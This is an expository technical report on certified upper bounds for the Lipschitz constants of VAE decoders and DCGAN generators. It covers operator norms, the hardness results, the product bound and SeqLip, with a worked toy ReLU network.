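# Certified Lipschitz bounds for neural networks with high-dimensional outputs: VAE decoders and DCGAN generators

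## What does it mean to certify the Lipschitz constant of an image generator?

An image generator is a neural network that turns a latent vector, a short list of k numbers, into a picture, represented as a list of n pixel values. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of the distance between two pictures to the distance between the latent vectors that produced them, and it depends on how both distances are measured. If the constant is 4, moving the latent vector by 0.1 changes the picture by at most 0.4. Certifying the constant means proving an upper bound on this ratio for all pairs of latent vectors in the region under study.

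Such a bound limits how much the outputs from a small latent region can vary. In *diffGHOST* (2026), a paper on synthetic trajectories, the latent vector stays in a box whose diagonal has length d. A decoder with Lipschitz constant L then keeps its output within L·d/2 of its output at the centre of the box, and the paper uses that distance as its limit on added noise. The constant can also be too small. A continuous generator that produces two well-separated families of images must also produce intermediate outputs. According to *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation* (2026), it can keep these rare only if it changes sharply enough, which requires a large constant.

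### Decoders, generators and their layers

A variational autoencoder (VAE), which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in 2013, consists of two networks, an encoder that compresses an image into a latent vector and a decoder that reconstructs the image from that vector. The training objective has one term that rewards accurate reconstruction and another that keeps the encodings close to a simple probability distribution. After training, the decoder alone can generate a new image from a latent vector drawn at random from that distribution.

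A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder. Its generator turns random latent vectors into images and is trained against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. Alec Radford, Luke Metz and Soumith Chintala proposed DCGAN, a GAN built from convolutional layers, in 2015. The difference in training hardly matters for certification, because a trained VAE decoder and a trained GAN generator are both fixed functions f from k numbers to n numbers. "Generator" will mean either.

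VAE decoders and DCGAN generators are both chains of simple steps. A fully connected layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds a bias vector, so every output value depends on every input value. A transposed convolution is also a matrix multiplication, but most entries of the matrix are zero and the rest are the same few weights repeated. The layer multiplies a small array of weights by each value on a coarse grid, places each result over a patch of a finer grid, and adds the values where patches overlap. If neighbouring patches start two pixels apart, the finer grid is roughly twice as wide and twice as tall as the coarse one.

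An activation function between these linear layers acts on each value separately. The usual one is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns x when x is positive and zero otherwise. At the end, a sigmoid maps each pixel value into the range from 0 to 1, or a tanh maps it into the range from −1 to 1. The slope of the tanh never exceeds 1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves that the slope of the sigmoid never exceeds 1/4, correcting the value of 1 in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018).

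Actual sizes help here. Jordan and Dimakis (2021), in *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models*, trained VAEs and GANs on MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels) and on CIFAR-10 (colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each). The output dimension n is therefore 784 or 3,072. Their smallest decoder takes 20 latent coordinates through layers of 200 and 400 units to the pixels. Their DCGAN takes 100 coordinates, spreads them over 256 small maps of 4 by 4 values, and for CIFAR-10 enlarges these to a full image in three more transposed convolutions. The latent dimension k thus runs from 20 to 100. (The paper is not quite consistent on this: its text gives 20 for every VAE, while its layer lists give 50 for the medium-sized and the convolutional one, and leave out the largest.)

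### The constant, its norms and its region

Measuring a change in a vector takes a norm. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute values of the entries, the ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value among the entries. Let α stand for the norm on the latent side and β for the norm on the image side. The Lipschitz constant of f over a region X is then

L^(α,β)(f, X) = sup ‖f(x) − f(y)‖_β / ‖x − y‖_α, over all pairs x ≠ y in X,

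where sup means the least number that none of the ratios exceeds.

Most of what follows concerns L^(∞,1), which measures latent changes in the ℓ∞ norm and image changes in the ℓ1 norm. A latent step of size ε can move every coordinate by up to ε, and the resulting change in the image is the sum of the absolute changes in its pixels. Jordan and Dimakis chose ℓ∞ because it is standard in work on certified robustness, and ℓ1 because a vector's ℓ1 norm is at least as large as any of its other ℓp norms. An upper bound on L^(∞,1) is therefore also an upper bound on L^(∞,2) and L^(∞,∞), though it may be very loose for those.

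A constant is global if X is the whole input space and local if X is a smaller region. The local region is usually an ℓ∞ ball, the set of latent vectors whose coordinates are each within ε of a chosen centre's. Such a ball is a hyperbox, meaning that each coordinate varies independently within an interval. Jordan and Dimakis centre the box on the encoding of a test image for VAEs and on a random latent vector for GANs. In *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) explain that local constants are preferred because a global one has to hold even for points far apart, so it can be much too large to describe how the network behaves near any given input.

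*Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) uses "local" in a second sense. It fixes one of the two points at a nominal input and varies only the other, whereas this report always lets both vary. Fixing a point can give a smaller constant. For a single ReLU on the interval from −1 to 1, if one point is fixed at −1, the largest ratio of output change to input change is 1/2, reached when the other point is 1. If both points can vary, the largest ratio is 1, reached by any two distinct positive points.

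### From pairs of points to the Jacobian

Checking all pairs of points is hopeless, so every method works with derivatives. The Jacobian J(x) is the n-by-k matrix of derivatives of all outputs with respect to all inputs at the point x. Near x, a small step v in latent space changes the picture by about J(x)v. The operator norm

‖M‖_(α→β) = max ‖Mv‖_β, over all v with ‖v‖_α ≤ 1,

is the most that a matrix M can stretch a vector when one measures the input in α and the output in β. The link between the two notions is that

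L^(α,β)(f, X) = sup ‖J(x)‖_(α→β), over all x in X.

To see why, we can follow the straight segment from x to y. The output changes along it at the rate J(y − x), whose β-norm is at most the operator norm of J times ‖x − y‖_α. These changes add up to f(y) − f(x), so its norm is at most the largest operator norm on the segment times ‖x − y‖_α. No ratio in the definition can therefore exceed the largest operator norm in the region. Conversely, f is almost linear close to a point where the operator norm is at or very near its largest value, so a small enough step from that point in the direction J stretches most gives a ratio arbitrarily close to the operator norm there.

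Scaman and Virmaux give the equality for the ℓ2 norm over the whole input space. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, extend it to arbitrary norms, local regions and functions with kinks. They state it for any open region, but their proof uses the line segment between the two points being compared, which must therefore lie inside the region. The equality can fail without this condition. For example, on a ring with a slit cut through it, a function can rise gradually all the way round and still take very different values at two neighbouring points on either side of the slit. Luo and colleagues explicitly require a convex region in their result for functions with a single output. Hyperboxes are convex, so the equality holds on all the regions considered here.

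The same quantity has a second form, which turns out to be the more useful one when n is large. The dual of a norm α, written α′, is

‖w‖_(α′) = max uᵀw, over all u with ‖u‖_α ≤ 1.

The norms ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are each other's duals, and ℓ2 is its own. Since taking the dual twice leads back to the original norm, ‖Mv‖_β is the largest value of uᵀMv over vectors u with ‖u‖_(β′) ≤ 1. Maximising over v first and u second, instead of the other way round, gives

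‖M‖_(α→β) = max ‖Mᵀu‖_(α′), over all u with ‖u‖_(β′) ≤ 1.

So the Lipschitz constant is also the largest α′-norm of J(x)ᵀu over all points x in the region and all admissible vectors u on the image side. For L^(∞,1), each entry of u can take any value between −1 and 1, and the result is measured in ℓ1. The vector J(x)ᵀu is a vector-Jacobian product with only k entries, and backpropagation, the standard gradient algorithm for neural networks, computes it without forming the n-by-k matrix.

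### Kinks

A ReLU has no derivative at zero, so a ReLU network has no Jacobian at inputs where some unit receives exactly zero. By Rademacher's theorem, a Lipschitz function is differentiable except on a set of measure zero, but a proof still has to cover the exceptions. The usual tool is the Clarke Jacobian. At a point x, it is the set of all weighted averages of the limits that Jacobians approach along sequences of differentiable points converging to x. For one ReLU, it contains only 0 at negative inputs, only 1 at positive inputs, and every number from 0 to 1 at zero.

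Jordan and Dimakis show that the equality still holds when the Clarke Jacobian replaces the ordinary one. At a kink, the Clarke Jacobian is a set of averages of matrices, each of which is a limit of ordinary Jacobians from nearby points. A norm is convex, so it is largest over this set at one of the matrices being averaged, and the kinks therefore do not raise the constant.

Software can compute the wrong slope at these points. Jordan and Dimakis give the example of the identity function written as 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), whose slope is 1 everywhere. PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, sets the slope of the ReLU at zero to 0, so its chain rule returns 2 at x = 0. The error arises because the two ReLUs have their kinks at the same input. Jordan and Dimakis prove that for almost all weights no such coincidence occurs, and that the chain rule, allowing any slope from 0 to 1 at each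 kink, then yields exactly the Clarke Jacobian. For an upper bound alone, it is enough to allow every slope from 0 to 1 for any unit that might be at its kink.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

One toy generator will serve to compare the methods by number. It has two latent coordinates, z1 and z2, three hidden ReLU units and two outputs, which stand in for pixels:

h1 = ReLU(z1 + z2), h2 = ReLU(z1 − z2), h3 = ReLU(2z1 + 2z2 − 10)

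f1 = h1 + h2 + h3, f2 = h1 − h2 + h3

The region is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around the point (1, 0.5), which is the box where z1 is between 0.5 and 1.5 and z2 is between 0 and 1. Over this box, z1 + z2 ranges from 0.5 to 2.5 and z1 − z2 ranges from −0.5 to 1.5. These ranges determine the state of each unit.

| Unit | Value before the ReLU | Range over the box | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | z1 + z2 | 0.5 to 2.5 | always on |
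| h2 | z1 − z2 | −0.5 to 1.5 | unstable |
| h3 | 2z1 + 2z2 − 10 | −9 to −5 | always off |

An unstable neuron is a ReLU unit that is on for some inputs in the region and off for others. Let d be the slope of the second ReLU, which is 1 where z1 exceeds z2, 0 where z2 exceeds z1, and anything from 0 to 1 where they are equal. The first unit adds (1, 1) to the gradient of both outputs. The second adds d·(1, −1) to the gradient of f1 and d·(−1, 1) to the gradient of f2. The third adds nothing. The Jacobian therefore has first row (1 + d, 1 − d) and second row (1 − d, 1 + d).

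The ∞→1 operator norm of J is the largest ℓ1 norm of Jv over vectors v with both entries between −1 and 1. This norm is convex in v, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the square, and we only need to check four vectors. For v = (1, 1), the product Jv is (2, 2), with ℓ1 norm 4 for every d. For v = (1, −1), it is (2d, −2d), with norm 4d, which is at most 4. The other two corners are the negatives of these and give the same norms. So the exact value of L^(∞,1) over the box is 4.

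The ratio reaches 4 between the latent vectors (0.5, 0) and (1.5, 1), whose outputs are (1, 0) and (3, 2). The latent vector moves by 1 in ℓ∞ and the output by 4 in ℓ1. For the same network and box, measuring the output in ℓ2 or ℓ∞ gives smaller constants. L^(∞,2) is 2√2, about 2.83, and L^(∞,∞) is 2.

The global constant is three times as large as the constant on the box, entirely because of the third unit, which is inactive inside the box. Wherever z1 + z2 exceeds 5, this unit switches on and adds 2 to every entry of the Jacobian. The Jacobian then maps v = (1, 1) to (6, 6), and its ∞→1 norm is 12. No other region gives a larger norm, so L^(∞,1) over all inputs is 12.

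### Proved bounds and sampled estimates

One easy way to estimate a Lipschitz constant from data is to draw pairs of points and compute the ratio in the definition. Another is to draw single points and compute the norm of the Jacobian at each. Both give lower bounds on the constant. More samples can raise the estimate towards the constant, but they can't rule out a steeper place between the samples. In the toy network, the pair (0.5, 0) and (1.5, 0) gives a ratio of only 2. Jacobian norms do better inside the box, where every sample gives exactly 4. But if all the samples have z1 + z2 below 5, none will give a value above 4, however many there are, even though the global constant is 12.

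Jordan and Dimakis measured how much sampling underestimates the Lipschitz constant, using networks small enough to compute it exactly. One set of networks, with 60 hidden units, was trained to distinguish the digits 1 and 7. The other, with 70, was trained on a synthetic task. The largest gradient norm over a random selection of points was 42% below the true constant on the digits and 33% below it on the synthetic task. They also tested CLEVER, which applies extreme-value statistics to sampled gradients to extrapolate to the maximum. Its estimate was 37% too low on the digits and 28% too high on the synthetic task. Because CLEVER can err in either direction, it provides neither a lower nor an upper bound, so Luo and colleagues do not count it as a formal certificate.

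A certified bound is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, with a proof that covers every point of the region. The proof typically replaces the true set of Jacobians with a larger set that is easier to search. The largest norm over the larger set is therefore at least as large as the true maximum. Suppose a method cannot establish that the third unit of the toy network is off throughout the box. It must then allow that unit any slope from 0 to 1, and the best bound it can reach is 12, which is valid but three times the true value.

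A guarantee requires an upper bound, which may overestimate the Lipschitz constant but never underestimates it. Scaman and Virmaux consider upper bounds more valuable than lower bounds because they ensure that a small change of input produces a small change of output, which a lower bound cannot do. Exact values would be better, but computing them is feasible only for very small networks. For larger ones, Shi and colleagues expect no more than guaranteed upper bounds, as tight as the available computing time permits. Sampling is still useful alongside a certified bound. A sampled Jacobian norm is a lower bound on the true constant, so the certified bound can exceed the true constant by at most the difference between the two.

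## Why does a high-dimensional output make the problem harder?

If a network has only one output, its Jacobian is a single row, the gradient g, and its operator norm is the dual norm of g. With latent steps measured in ℓ∞, this is |g1| + … + |gk|, because the most effective step moves every coordinate by the full amount in the direction that raises the output. This sum is easy to compute, and the only hard part is finding the point x where it is largest.

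With n outputs, the search over points x contains a second search, at each point, for the latent direction that changes the output most. A direction that changes one pixel a lot may hardly change another, so the operator norm depends on the largest overall change across all pixels. Jordan and Dimakis identify this as the central technical difficulty with generative models, since methods for scalar networks do not carry over directly.

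### A linear generator is already hard

The second search is easiest to see in a linear map f(z) = Wz, where W is an n-by-k matrix. The Jacobian is W at every point, so no search over latent space is needed, and L^(∞,1) is the ∞→1 norm of W. A two-pixel example is f(z) = (z1 + z2, z1 − z2). The step (1, 1) changes the picture by (2, 0), and the step (1, −1) changes it by (0, 2). Both changes have an ℓ1 norm of 2. The other two corners of the square [−1, 1]² are the negatives of these steps and give the same value, so the ∞→1 norm of W is 2.

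In general the maximum lies at one of the 2^k corners of the cube, where every entry is 1 or −1. *Approximating Matrix p-norms* (2010) describes the problem as choosing a sign for each column of W so that the signed sum of the columns is as long as possible. Each column is the change in the picture that one latent coordinate produces.

Jiří Rohn proved that computing the ∞→1 norm is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in time polynomial in the size of the matrix unless P = NP. *Matrix P-norms are NP-hard to approximate if p ≠ 1, 2, ∞* (Hendrickx and Olshevsky, 2009) gives a short proof that starts from a graph. The graph can be turned into a generator with one latent coordinate for each vertex and one output for each edge, where each output is the difference between the coordinates at the edge's two ends. A corner of the cube assigns 1 or −1 to each vertex. An edge whose ends have different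 signs contributes 2 to the ℓ1 norm of the output, and any other edge contributes 0. The ∞→1 norm is therefore twice the largest number of edges that a division of the vertices into two groups can cut. For a triangle, the best division cuts two of the three edges, and the norm is 4. Finding the best division of an arbitrary graph is the maximum cut problem, a standard NP-hard problem.

In this construction the number of latent coordinates, k, grows with the graph, whereas a real generator has few. When k is small enough, it is feasible to try all 2^k corners. This requires about a million matrix-vector products for k = 20, which can be done in seconds, but about 10^30 for k = 100. The problem is fixed-parameter tractable in k, meaning that the running time is a function of k alone multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the matrix.

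The choice of latent norm matters a good deal. The products Wᵀu, for all u with entries between −1 and 1, form a zonotope in k dimensions, with one generator for each of the n pixels. L^(∞,1) is the largest ℓ1 norm on this zonotope, and L^(2,1) is the largest ℓ2 norm. *Parameterized Complexity of Lp-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Das, Froese and colleagues, 2026) proves that maximising the ℓ2 norm over a zonotope is W[1]-hard in the dimension. This is strong evidence that no algorithm can solve the problem in time f(k) multiplied by a polynomial in the input size, for any function f. The best exact methods the paper cites essentially enumerate the zonotope's vertices, in time that grows as n^(k−1), which is about 10^55 for 784 pixels and 20 latent coordinates.

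For a linear generator z ↦ Wz with n outputs, measuring the output in the ℓ1 norm is equivalent to adding a hidden layer of 2n ReLUs. Since |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t), ‖Wz‖_1 is itself a one-output network with that hidden layer, and its Lipschitz constant in the ℓ∞ norm equals the ∞→1 norm of W. If the generator produces MNIST images, the added layer has 1,568 units.

### Easy and hard operator norms

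Some pairs of norms avoid the exponential search. The ℓ1 ball in k dimensions has only 2k corners, one in each positive and negative coordinate direction, so when the input norm is ℓ1, the matrix norm can be computed by checking each column. By duality, when the output norm is ℓ∞, it can be computed by checking each row. The 2→2 norm can be computed from eigenvalues. The last column of the table gives the values for the two-pixel example.

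| Norm of W | Computation | Value for (z1 + z2, z1 − z2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1→β, for any β | largest β-norm of a column | 2 for β = 1; √2 for β = 2; 1 for β = ∞ |
| α→∞, for any α | largest α′-norm of a row | 1 for α = 1; √2 for α = 2; 2 for α = ∞ |
| 2→2 | largest singular value | √2 |
| ∞→1 | NP-hard | 2 |
| ∞→2 | NP-hard | 2 |
| 2→1 | NP-hard | 2 |

The graph construction also shows that the ∞→2 norm is hard to compute, because that norm equals twice the square root of the maximum cut. The 2→1 norm of a matrix is the ∞→2 norm of its transpose, so it is equally hard. Daureen Steinberg conjectured that only the cases in the first three rows of the table can be computed in polynomial time. According to *Estimating the matrix p→q norm* (2023), she proved hardness whenever p > q, and Hendrickx and Olshevsky proved it for p = q, for every rational p other than 1 and 2. *Approximating Operator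 Norms via Generalized Krivine Rounding* (2018) cites a proof that even approximating the ∞→1 norm within any factor below π/2 is NP-hard.

### What nonlinearity adds

A ReLU generator divides its latent space into linear regions, within which no unit switches between on and off, and it has a different Jacobian in each region. A first layer of 200 units, as in Jordan and Dimakis's smallest decoder, can divide a 20-dimensional latent space into more than 10^27 regions, although a small box intersects far fewer of them.

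The problem is already hard with a single output. Scaman and Virmaux proved in 2018 that computing the global ℓ2 constant of a ReLU network with one hidden layer is NP-hard. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to every ℓp norm and shows that the problem is also W[1]-hard in the input dimension, so a low-dimensional latent space doesn't remove the difficulty. The paper's lower bounds on running time assume the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that no algorithm solves the satisfiability problem 3-SAT in subexponential time. Under that hypothesis, going through the linear regions one by one is essentially the best possible exact method in the worst case.

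Simplifying the network does not make the problem much easier. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, study sums of ReLUs in which every output weight is 1. Such a function is convex, so it is easy to minimise, but deciding whether its ℓ2 Lipschitz constant reaches a given threshold is still NP-complete. Deep networks can be hard even with one input and one output. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) builds such networks by composing tent-shaped functions, each made from a few ReLUs, to fold an interval into exponentially many pieces. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation ratio below 22/21 for these networks unless P = NP.

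The result that bears most directly on certified bounds is the inapproximability theorem in Jordan and Dimakis's 2020 paper. It concerns scalar ReLU networks with d inputs and the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ constants. Assuming the exponential time hypothesis, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can approximate either constant to within a factor on the order of d^(1−c), for any c > 0. (The paper's main text describes d as the encoding size of the network, but the theorem and the construction in its proof fit the number of inputs.)

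The proof encodes another graph problem, finding the largest independent set, which is the largest set of vertices with no edge between any two. The network has one input per vertex, and its first layer clamps each input to the range from −1 to 1. The second layer has one unit per vertex, which is active only when that vertex's input is close to 1 and its neighbours' inputs are all close to −1, so two neighbouring vertices can't both have active units. The output weights ensure that each active unit adds at most 1 to the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, and there is a point at which every active unit adds exactly 1. The largest gradient norm therefore equals the size of the largest independent set, which is among the hardest quantities to approximate.

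The proof takes the whole input space as its region, but the same construction also makes the local problem hard on the cube from −1 to 1, because the clamped inputs stop varying outside it. If the hypothesis holds, any certified bound computable in polynomial time must therefore be loose by nearly a factor of d on some networks.

These are worst-case results, and the networks in the proofs have thresholds tuned so that units switch on only near particular corners of a cube. The theorems don't imply that training produces such networks. On the digit classifiers with 60 hidden units, Jordan and Dimakis computed the exact constant by mixed-integer programming in 69 seconds on average, while a linear-programming relaxation took 0.2 seconds and gave a value 39% too high. On the synthetic task, the relaxation's value was 362% too high. Both errors are far below the theorem's worst case, but they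 differ widely. Even the smallest decoder has ten times as many hidden units as the digit classifiers, so these figures are weak evidence about generators.

### Bounding one output at a time

An obvious way to avoid the second search is to treat the generator as n scalar networks, bound each one and combine the results. Luo and colleagues' rule for combining them is that, for finite p, the pth power of the ℓp constant of the stacked outputs is at most the sum of the pth powers of the separate constants. They state it with the same norm on inputs and outputs, but the argument works for any input norm. For L^(∞,1), the bound is the sum of the n pixels' constants.

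The scalar method has to run n times, once for each output, which means 784 runs for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10, though the runs can share some of the work. The exact method took 69 seconds on a small classifier, and at that rate 784 separate runs would take about 15 hours.

The sum can also be loose. In the two-pixel example, each row of W has ℓ1 norm 2, so the sum is 4, twice the true constant. The first pixel changes most for the step (1, 1) and the second for (1, −1), and no single step achieves both maximums. In the worked network of the previous section, the sum is exact. Both outputs have constant 2 over the box and the step (1, 1) achieves both, so the true constant is 4.

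For a linear generator with latent dimension k, this loss is at most a factor of √(2k), which is about 6 for k = 20 and 14 for k = 100. The bound follows from Khintchine's inequality, which bounds the average size of a randomly signed sum from below. If the signs of v are chosen at random, each pixel changes on average by at least 1/√2 times the ℓ2 norm of its row, and so by at least 1/√(2k) times its ℓ1 norm. At least one v produces a total change no smaller than the average total, so the sum over rows is at most √(2k) times the true norm. The two-pixel example, with k = 2, reaches this bound of 2.

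A nonlinear generator has no such ceiling, because each pixel can change fastest at a different point x as well as in a different direction. Consider a generator with one latent coordinate z running from 0 to n. Pixel i is 0 until z reaches i − 1, rises linearly to 1 at z = i, and stays there. Each pixel has Lipschitz constant 1, so the constants sum to n. But only one pixel changes at a time, so the true L^(∞,1) is 1. With 784 pixels, the sum is 784 times too large, even if every separate constant is exact.

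For the ℓ∞ output norm, bounding each pixel separately adds no looseness. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change in any single pixel, so L^(∞,∞) is exactly the largest of the n per-pixel constants. Looseness arises when a bound adds up per-pixel maxima that occur at different inputs.

### The cost of measuring the output in ℓ1

An upper bound on L^(∞,1) is also one on L^(∞,2) and L^(∞,∞), as the previous section explained, but it may be far from tight. For a vector w with n entries,

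‖w‖_2 ≤ ‖w‖_1 ≤ √n·‖w‖_2 and ‖w‖_∞ ≤ ‖w‖_1 ≤ n·‖w‖_∞.

The exact value of L^(∞,1) can therefore be up to √n times L^(∞,2) and up to n times L^(∞,∞). For MNIST, √n is 28, and for CIFAR-10 it is about 55. Any looseness in the bound makes the certified value larger still.

The gap between the norms depends on how the change is spread over the image. If only one pixel changes, all three norms are equal. If m pixels change by equal amounts and the rest stay fixed, the ℓ1 norm is √m times the ℓ2 norm and m times the ℓ∞ norm. The gap is therefore largest when a latent step brightens the whole image evenly, and smaller when it shifts a thin pen stroke. In the worked network, where n = 2, the constants for the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms are 4, 2√2 and 2. They differ by the largest possible factors because both outputs change equally along the steepest direction.

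Converting in the other direction can also loosen the bound. A bound on L^(2,2), which involves only the easy 2→2 norm, can be turned into a bound on L^(∞,1) by multiplying it by √k for the latent norm and √n for the output norm. The combined factor is about 125 for 20 latent coordinates and 784 pixels, and about 554 for 100 coordinates and 3,072 values. The converted bound is always valid, but it can be far looser than a direct bound on L^(∞,1).

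### Searching over vector-Jacobian products

The dual form of the operator norm, derived in the previous section, turns the two searches into one:

L^(α,β)(f, X) = sup ‖J(x)ᵀu‖_(α′), over all x in X and all u with ‖u‖_(β′) ≤ 1.

For a fixed u, the vector J(x)ᵀu is the gradient of uᵀf, the sum of the pixels weighted by u1 to un. So the generator's Lipschitz constant is the largest scalar Lipschitz constant among all these weighted sums. In the worked network, u = (1, 1) gives f1 + f2, which equals 2(z1 + z2) on the box and has constant 4. The choice u = (1, −1) gives f1 − f2 = 2h2, which also has constant 4, reached where the second unit is on. Bounding one output at a time covers only u = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1), each of which has constant 2.

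The choice of β determines how many weighted sums matter, because a convex function on the dual ball is largest at an extreme point:

- For β = ∞, the dual ball is the ℓ1 ball, whose corners are the single pixels and their negatives. There are n scalar problems, which is why bounding one pixel at a time is exact there.
- For β = 1, the dual ball is a cube with 2^n corners, one for each way of giving every pixel a sign. With 784 pixels, that is about 10^236 scalar problems.
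- For β = 2, the dual ball is round and has infinitely many extreme points.

The cube for β = 1 also contains the dual balls for all other ℓp norms. An ℓ1 bound can overstate the Lipschitz constants for those norms because the search includes vectors u outside their dual balls.

Solving 10^236 problems one by one is infeasible, so a method has to treat u as ranging over a whole set. Backpropagation starts with u and multiplies it alternately by transposed weight matrices and by the slopes of the activation functions. With one fixed u, the vector that reaches the last hidden layer is known exactly, including its signs (if a sigmoid or tanh follows the last weight matrix, its slopes are uncertain but never negative). The main uncertainty is in the slopes of the unstable neurons. If u ranges over a cube, that vector is also uncertain, so each unstable neuron multiplies an unknown slope by an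 unknown entry that may have either sign.

The unknown entries also depend on one another. In the worked network, the entries that reach the first two hidden units are u1 + u2 and u1 − u2. Each can take any value from −2 to 2, but if one is 2, the other must be 0. A method that keeps only the two ranges ignores this dependence and allows products that no u could produce.

Even so, the dual form has a practical advantage for generators because every vector J(x)ᵀu has only k entries. If a set in k dimensions contains all of these vectors, the largest α′-norm in the set is a certified bound, and so is any proven upper limit on that norm.

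## Can layer norms alone bound a generator?

The cheapest certified bound treats each layer separately and multiplies the results. For a generator with K linear layers and ReLUs between them, the chain rule gives the Jacobian as

J(x) = W_K · D_(K−1)(x) · W_(K−1) · … · D_1(x) · W_1,

where W_i is the weight matrix of layer i and D_i(x) is a diagonal matrix containing the slopes of the ReLUs that follow it. The norm of a product of matrices is at most the product of their norms. ReLU slopes lie between 0 and 1, so D_i(x) never lengthens a vector in any ℓp norm. Its factor is therefore at most 1, and

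‖J(x)‖ ≤ ‖W_K‖ · … · ‖W_1‖ for every x.

This is the product bound. A tanh after the last layer leaves it unchanged, and a sigmoid divides it by 4. Scaman and Virmaux trace the bound to a 2014 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues. Their algorithm, AutoLip, extends it to any network that automatic differentiation can handle. It multiplies the constants along each path and adds the products where paths meet.

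The output dimension n affects the amount of computation only through the size of the last weight matrix. The calculation does not search over latent points or over vectors u on the image side. In the ℓ2 norm, it uses only the largest singular value of each layer's weight matrix, and the largest matrix in the smallest MNIST decoder is 784 by 400.

For L^(∞,1), the chain of norms has to start in ℓ∞ and end in ℓ1. We can choose the norms in between freely, as long as each layer's input norm matches the previous layer's output norm. But the only norm from ℓ∞ that is easy to compute is ∞→∞, which also ends in ℓ∞, so every chain needs either an NP-hard norm or a conversion factor to reach ℓ1. The worked network is small enough to try several chains.

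| Norms along the chain | First layer | Second layer | Conversion | Bound on L^(∞,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞→∞, then ∞→1 | 4 | 4 | none | 16 |
| ∞→1, then 1→1 | 6 | 2 | none | 12 |
| 2→2, then 2→2 | √10 | 2 | √k·√n = 2 | 12.65 |

The true constant is 4 on the box and 12 over all inputs. In the first row, the bound of 4 × 4 = 16 has two separate sources of error. The step (1, 1) changes the values entering the three ReLUs by (2, 0, 4), and the largest entry, 4, is the first layer's norm. The second layer could produce a change of 16 only if the first and third entries were both 4 (or both −4), but no latent step of that size changes the first by more than 2. The gap between 16 and the global constant of 12 therefore comes from misalignment between the layers.

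The remaining factor of 3 arises because the product bound ignores the input region. The third unit is off throughout the box, and if we delete it, both layer norms fall to 2 and their product is 4, which is exact. But the product bound does not depend on x, so shrinking the box does not tighten it. Let P be the product bound on L^(2,2) for a decoder with 20 latent coordinates and 784 pixels between 0 and 1. Over a box of radius ε, the bound becomes vacuous once ε exceeds about 3.1/P, because it then allows two images to differ by more than the pixel range permits. If P is 1,000, the bound is vacuous for any box with sides longer than about 0.006.

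### Correcting for alignment

Depth makes misalignment worse because the errors from each layer multiply. Scaman and Virmaux measured this on networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer, where a grid search finds the global ℓ2 constant almost exactly.

| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 21 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 73 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17 |

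The product bound is 5 times too large with four layers and over 1,100 times too large with ten. With ten layers, the bound from SeqLip, an improved method, is about 144 times too large. SeqLip starts from the singular value decomposition W_i = U_i Σ_i V_iᵀ, in which V_iᵀ and U_i rotate or reflect and Σ_i stretches along the axes. The product bound is exact only if the ReLUs turn the direction in which one layer's output is longest into the direction that the next layer stretches most. They can rarely do this, because ReLU slopes can only shrink individual coordinates.

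SeqLip splits each inner Σ_i into two equal square roots and assigns one to the activation before the layer and one to the activation after it. The first and last layers each have only one neighbouring activation and keep their whole Σ. The bound is then a product with one factor per activation layer:

max ‖S_(i+1) V_(i+1)ᵀ diag(σ) U_i S_i‖_2, over all vectors σ with entries between 0 and 1,

where S_i is the share of Σ_i assigned to that activation. If the leading directions are random and all other singular values are negligible, each activation reduces the bound by a factor of about π in wide layers. For five linear layers that would be π⁴, or nearly 100. Scaman and Virmaux regard this as the best improvement one can hope for, since trained layers have several large singular values and their directions are not independent.

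The network in the worked example has a single activation layer, so SeqLip takes the largest ℓ2 norm of the Jacobian over all eight on-off patterns of the three units. This gives 6, compared with a product bound of 2√10 ≈ 6.32. It is the exact Lipschitz constant over the whole input space, but the true constant on the box is 2. SeqLip removes all of the alignment error but none of the region error, because σ ranges over all patterns, including those that no input in the box produces.

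SeqLip gives a certified bound when its maximum is computed exactly, which can be done by checking every pattern of zeros and ones for σ, because the norm is convex in σ. Scaman and Virmaux do this for layers of up to 20 units. For wider layers they use Greedy SeqLip, which uses gradient ascent and may stop at a local maximum. For very large layers they also keep only the 200 largest singular values. Both shortcuts can only lower the result, so it is no longer certified, although the paper lists it among its upper bounds. The error was at most 1% wherever they could check it, but those checks cover only narrow layers, and the smallest decoder has layers of 200 and 400 units.

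### The norm of a convolution

For convolutional generators, computing even a single layer's norm takes some effort. A 3-by-3 convolution with 64 input maps and 64 output maps has 36,864 weights. On a 32-by-32 grid, its matrix is 65,536 by 65,536, with more than four billion entries, most of them zero.

The standard way to estimate a layer's largest singular value is power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector v by TᵀT, where T is the layer's matrix, and rescales the result to length 1. Scaman and Virmaux avoid forming T by using automatic differentiation to compute TᵀTv as the gradient of ½‖f(v) − f(0)‖², where f is the layer. The length of Tv approaches the largest singular value from below, so stopping early gives an underestimate, and the size of the error is unknown without further analysis.

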